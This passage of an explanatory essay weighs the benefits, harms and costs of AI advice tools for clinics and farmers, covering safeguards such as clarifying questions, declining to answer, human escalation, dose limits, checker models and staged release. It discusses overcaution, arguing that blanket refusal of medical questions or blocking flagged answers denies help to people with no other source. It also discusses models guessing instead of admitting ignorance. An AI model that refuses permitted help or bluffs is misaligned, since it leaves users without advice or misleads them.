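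Poor local care could increase both the benefit and the harm from an AI tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards may have hidden a benefit, because a clinic that makes more mistakes has more to gain from a tool that catches them. But such a clinic is also likely to miss more of the tool's mistakes. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the tool's advice is wrong, and that rate has changed since the trial.

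### What stronger models change

Most of the field studies used GPT-4o or older models, and today's leading models are far stronger. They are less likely to misread a drug name or recommend a herbicide that kills the crop. A current model given the same notes would therefore probably have a harm rate below the 7.8% measured in 2024. But people with little money may not get the current model, because the free version of an assistant is often weaker than the paid one.

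Improving a model's medical knowledge solves only part of the problem. In the British experiment with ten medical scenarios, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them all the facts, so better knowledge could raise that figure by only about five percentage points. More was lost in conversation, when people left out facts and could not judge the models' suggestions. A newer model can reduce these losses by asking better questions and explaining its suggestions more clearly, but no published test on that scale has measured by how much.

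Other faults lie outside the model. No assistant can use a fact that the farmer leaves out or find a disease that the photograph does not show. A better model may detect a nonsensical transcript, but it cannot detect a wrong number that sounds plausible. A strong model's answers are also no easier for users to check.

Strength does not ensure that a model admits ignorance either. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that leading models guessed on anywhere from 4% to 59% of the questions that they could not answer correctly. These are not error rates, because they leave out the questions that the model got right. Suppose that two assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions:

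| | Guesses on 59% of the rest | Guesses on 4% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 1 |
| No answer | 12 | 29 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 20% | 2% |

The two assistants know the same amount, but one in five of the first assistant's answers is wrong. A doctor might still prefer the first because she can discard its bad guesses. The second is usually safer for a user who cannot tell good guesses from bad ones. The test covers factual questions rather than diagnosing sick children or diseased crops, so the percentages may differ in a clinic or on a farm. It shows that leading models differ greatly in how often they guess wrong, and a health ministry can ask about this before choosing one.

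### What each safeguard costs

Asking for missing facts is the best-supported safeguard available. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, patients answered about nine rounds of questions, and consultations became shorter for people with little schooling as well as for graduates. But those patients were already in a hospital, where they waited about half an hour anyway. A farmer who pays for data or is holding a crying child has less patience, and Plantix's founders rejected extra questions because they feared losing users. Digital Green's fine-tuned model often asked for a second photograph when it had already identified the problem. An assistant should therefore ask mainly when the answer would change its advice. Even then, it cannot obtain facts that the user cannot measure, such as blood pressure.

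Declining to answer prevents bad guesses but withholds help, which is most costly for people with nobody else to ask. A simple calculation shows when it is worthwhile. Let a right answer be worth 1 to the user, let a wrong one cost h, and let v be the value of whatever the user would do without an answer. If q is the chance that the assistant is right, answering is worth q − (1 − q)h on average, so the assistant should answer only when

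q > (h + v) / (1 + h)

In this table, v is 0 for a user with no other source. It is 0.5 for a user with a clinic nearby, to allow for travel, fees and the clinic's mistakes.

| Cost of a wrong answer (h) | Confidence needed, no other source | Confidence needed, clinic nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |

Having no other source of advice is a good reason to accept an uncertain answer about when to weed, but it hardly changes the standard for a drug that could kill, unless doing nothing is also dangerous. If leaving an illness untreated would harm the user by 5 on the same scale, v is −5, and the confidence needed in the bottom row falls from 91% to 45%. Refusing all medical questions would therefore do the most harm to seriously ill people far from a clinic. The assistant can also decline only part of a question. For example, it might refuse to guess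 a dose but still list the danger signs and explain how to keep a child with diarrhoea from becoming dehydrated. All of this requires the assistant to estimate its own chance of being right and to know whether the user has a clinic nearby.

Passing questions to a person avoids that choice but costs far more than software. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, they would ask about 14 million a year. At the prices Rutunda and colleagues paid, which they consider high, LLM answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about $62,000. Passing one question in ten to a nurse would add more than $5 million. Services with paid staff, such as PROMPTS, can answer urgent questions within a minute, while ASHABot's unpaid supervisors took days. The company behind a general-purpose assistant would also need staff who know the language, medicines and referral routes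 of every country it serves. Showing users the number of a staffed local hotline would be much cheaper.

Operators can detect a rise in harmful answers without having people check every answer. Reviewing 2,300 answers can usually detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and would cost about $21,000 at the $9.17 per review that Rutunda and colleagues paid their evaluators. They conclude that human review is unsustainable because checking every answer would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that rate.

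Limits on drug and pesticide doses are easy to apply once someone has compiled the list of maximum doses. A fixed ceiling would stop the tenfold overdose of imidacloprid in Digital Green's example. It would not have helped Wu, whose problem was the wrong chemical, and it would miss a hectare's worth of urea spread on one acre, because 120 kg is a normal amount for a hectare. It might also miss an unsuitable medicine, a common fault in AI Consult's harmful replies. For pesticides, simulated tests of Pezego in Ghana suggest that checking whether a product is registered for the crop works better.

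These limits also block some good advice. A doctor may have a reason to exceed the usual dose, and a farmer with a minor crop may find that no product is registered for it. Someone also has to maintain a separate list for each country. An out-of-date list is dangerous because users may assume that an answer that passed the check is officially approved.

A second model can check the first one's answers for a fraction of a cent. Such checks helped raise doctors' scores in the traffic-light trial and improved Pezego's answers. The Chinese primary care chatbot used two automatic filters, for unsafe content and for contradictions, and wrote a new answer when the first failed either one. A test for contradictions catches answers that a model makes up differently each time, but not a false claim that it repeats consistently. Checks also take time, and phone services already struggle to reply within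 five seconds.

Blocking flagged answers does more harm than sending them to a person for review, because users lose the sound answers that were flagged by mistake. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a checker that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would withhold more than five sound answers for every harmful one it stopped. For users with no other source, a second attempt at the answer or a clear warning may be better than no answer, although the Doubao mushroom case suggests that people do not always heed warnings.

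Staged release means starting with a few sites or users and expanding only if the results are good. It has exposed faults that laboratory tests missed. Before their main trial, the developers of the Chinese primary care chatbot tried it in rural areas. Only 4 of 10 people in mountainous regions could complete a consultation because of poor connections, so the developers rebuilt the software to work on weak connections. Penda found in its first month that alerts were slow and that clinicians rarely acted on them. In the later trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients. A review of that size can find common faults but may miss rare ones. By the 3/n rule, a harm that nobody sees in 1,000 patients could still affect three in every 1,000.

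Staging delays any benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues' results suggest how much that could matter. If their best estimate, 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, applied elsewhere, waiting a year would mean about 5,000 more failures in a programme with a million visits a year. At the unfavourable end of their range, waiting would instead prevent about 1,000. Operators may have to choose to delay without a regulator requiring it, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. A company can still stage new features for a general-purpose assistant that anyone can already download, such as dosing advice in a language that it has not tested.

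Horizon 1000 cannot equip 1,000 clinics on the same day, so it could stage its release with little extra delay. If the organisers chose the order at random, the clinics still waiting would serve as a comparison group. The organisers would have to pay to follow up patients in both groups, but 1,000 clinics could provide the more than 100,000 patients that researchers in Kenya needed to study deaths and hospital admissions.
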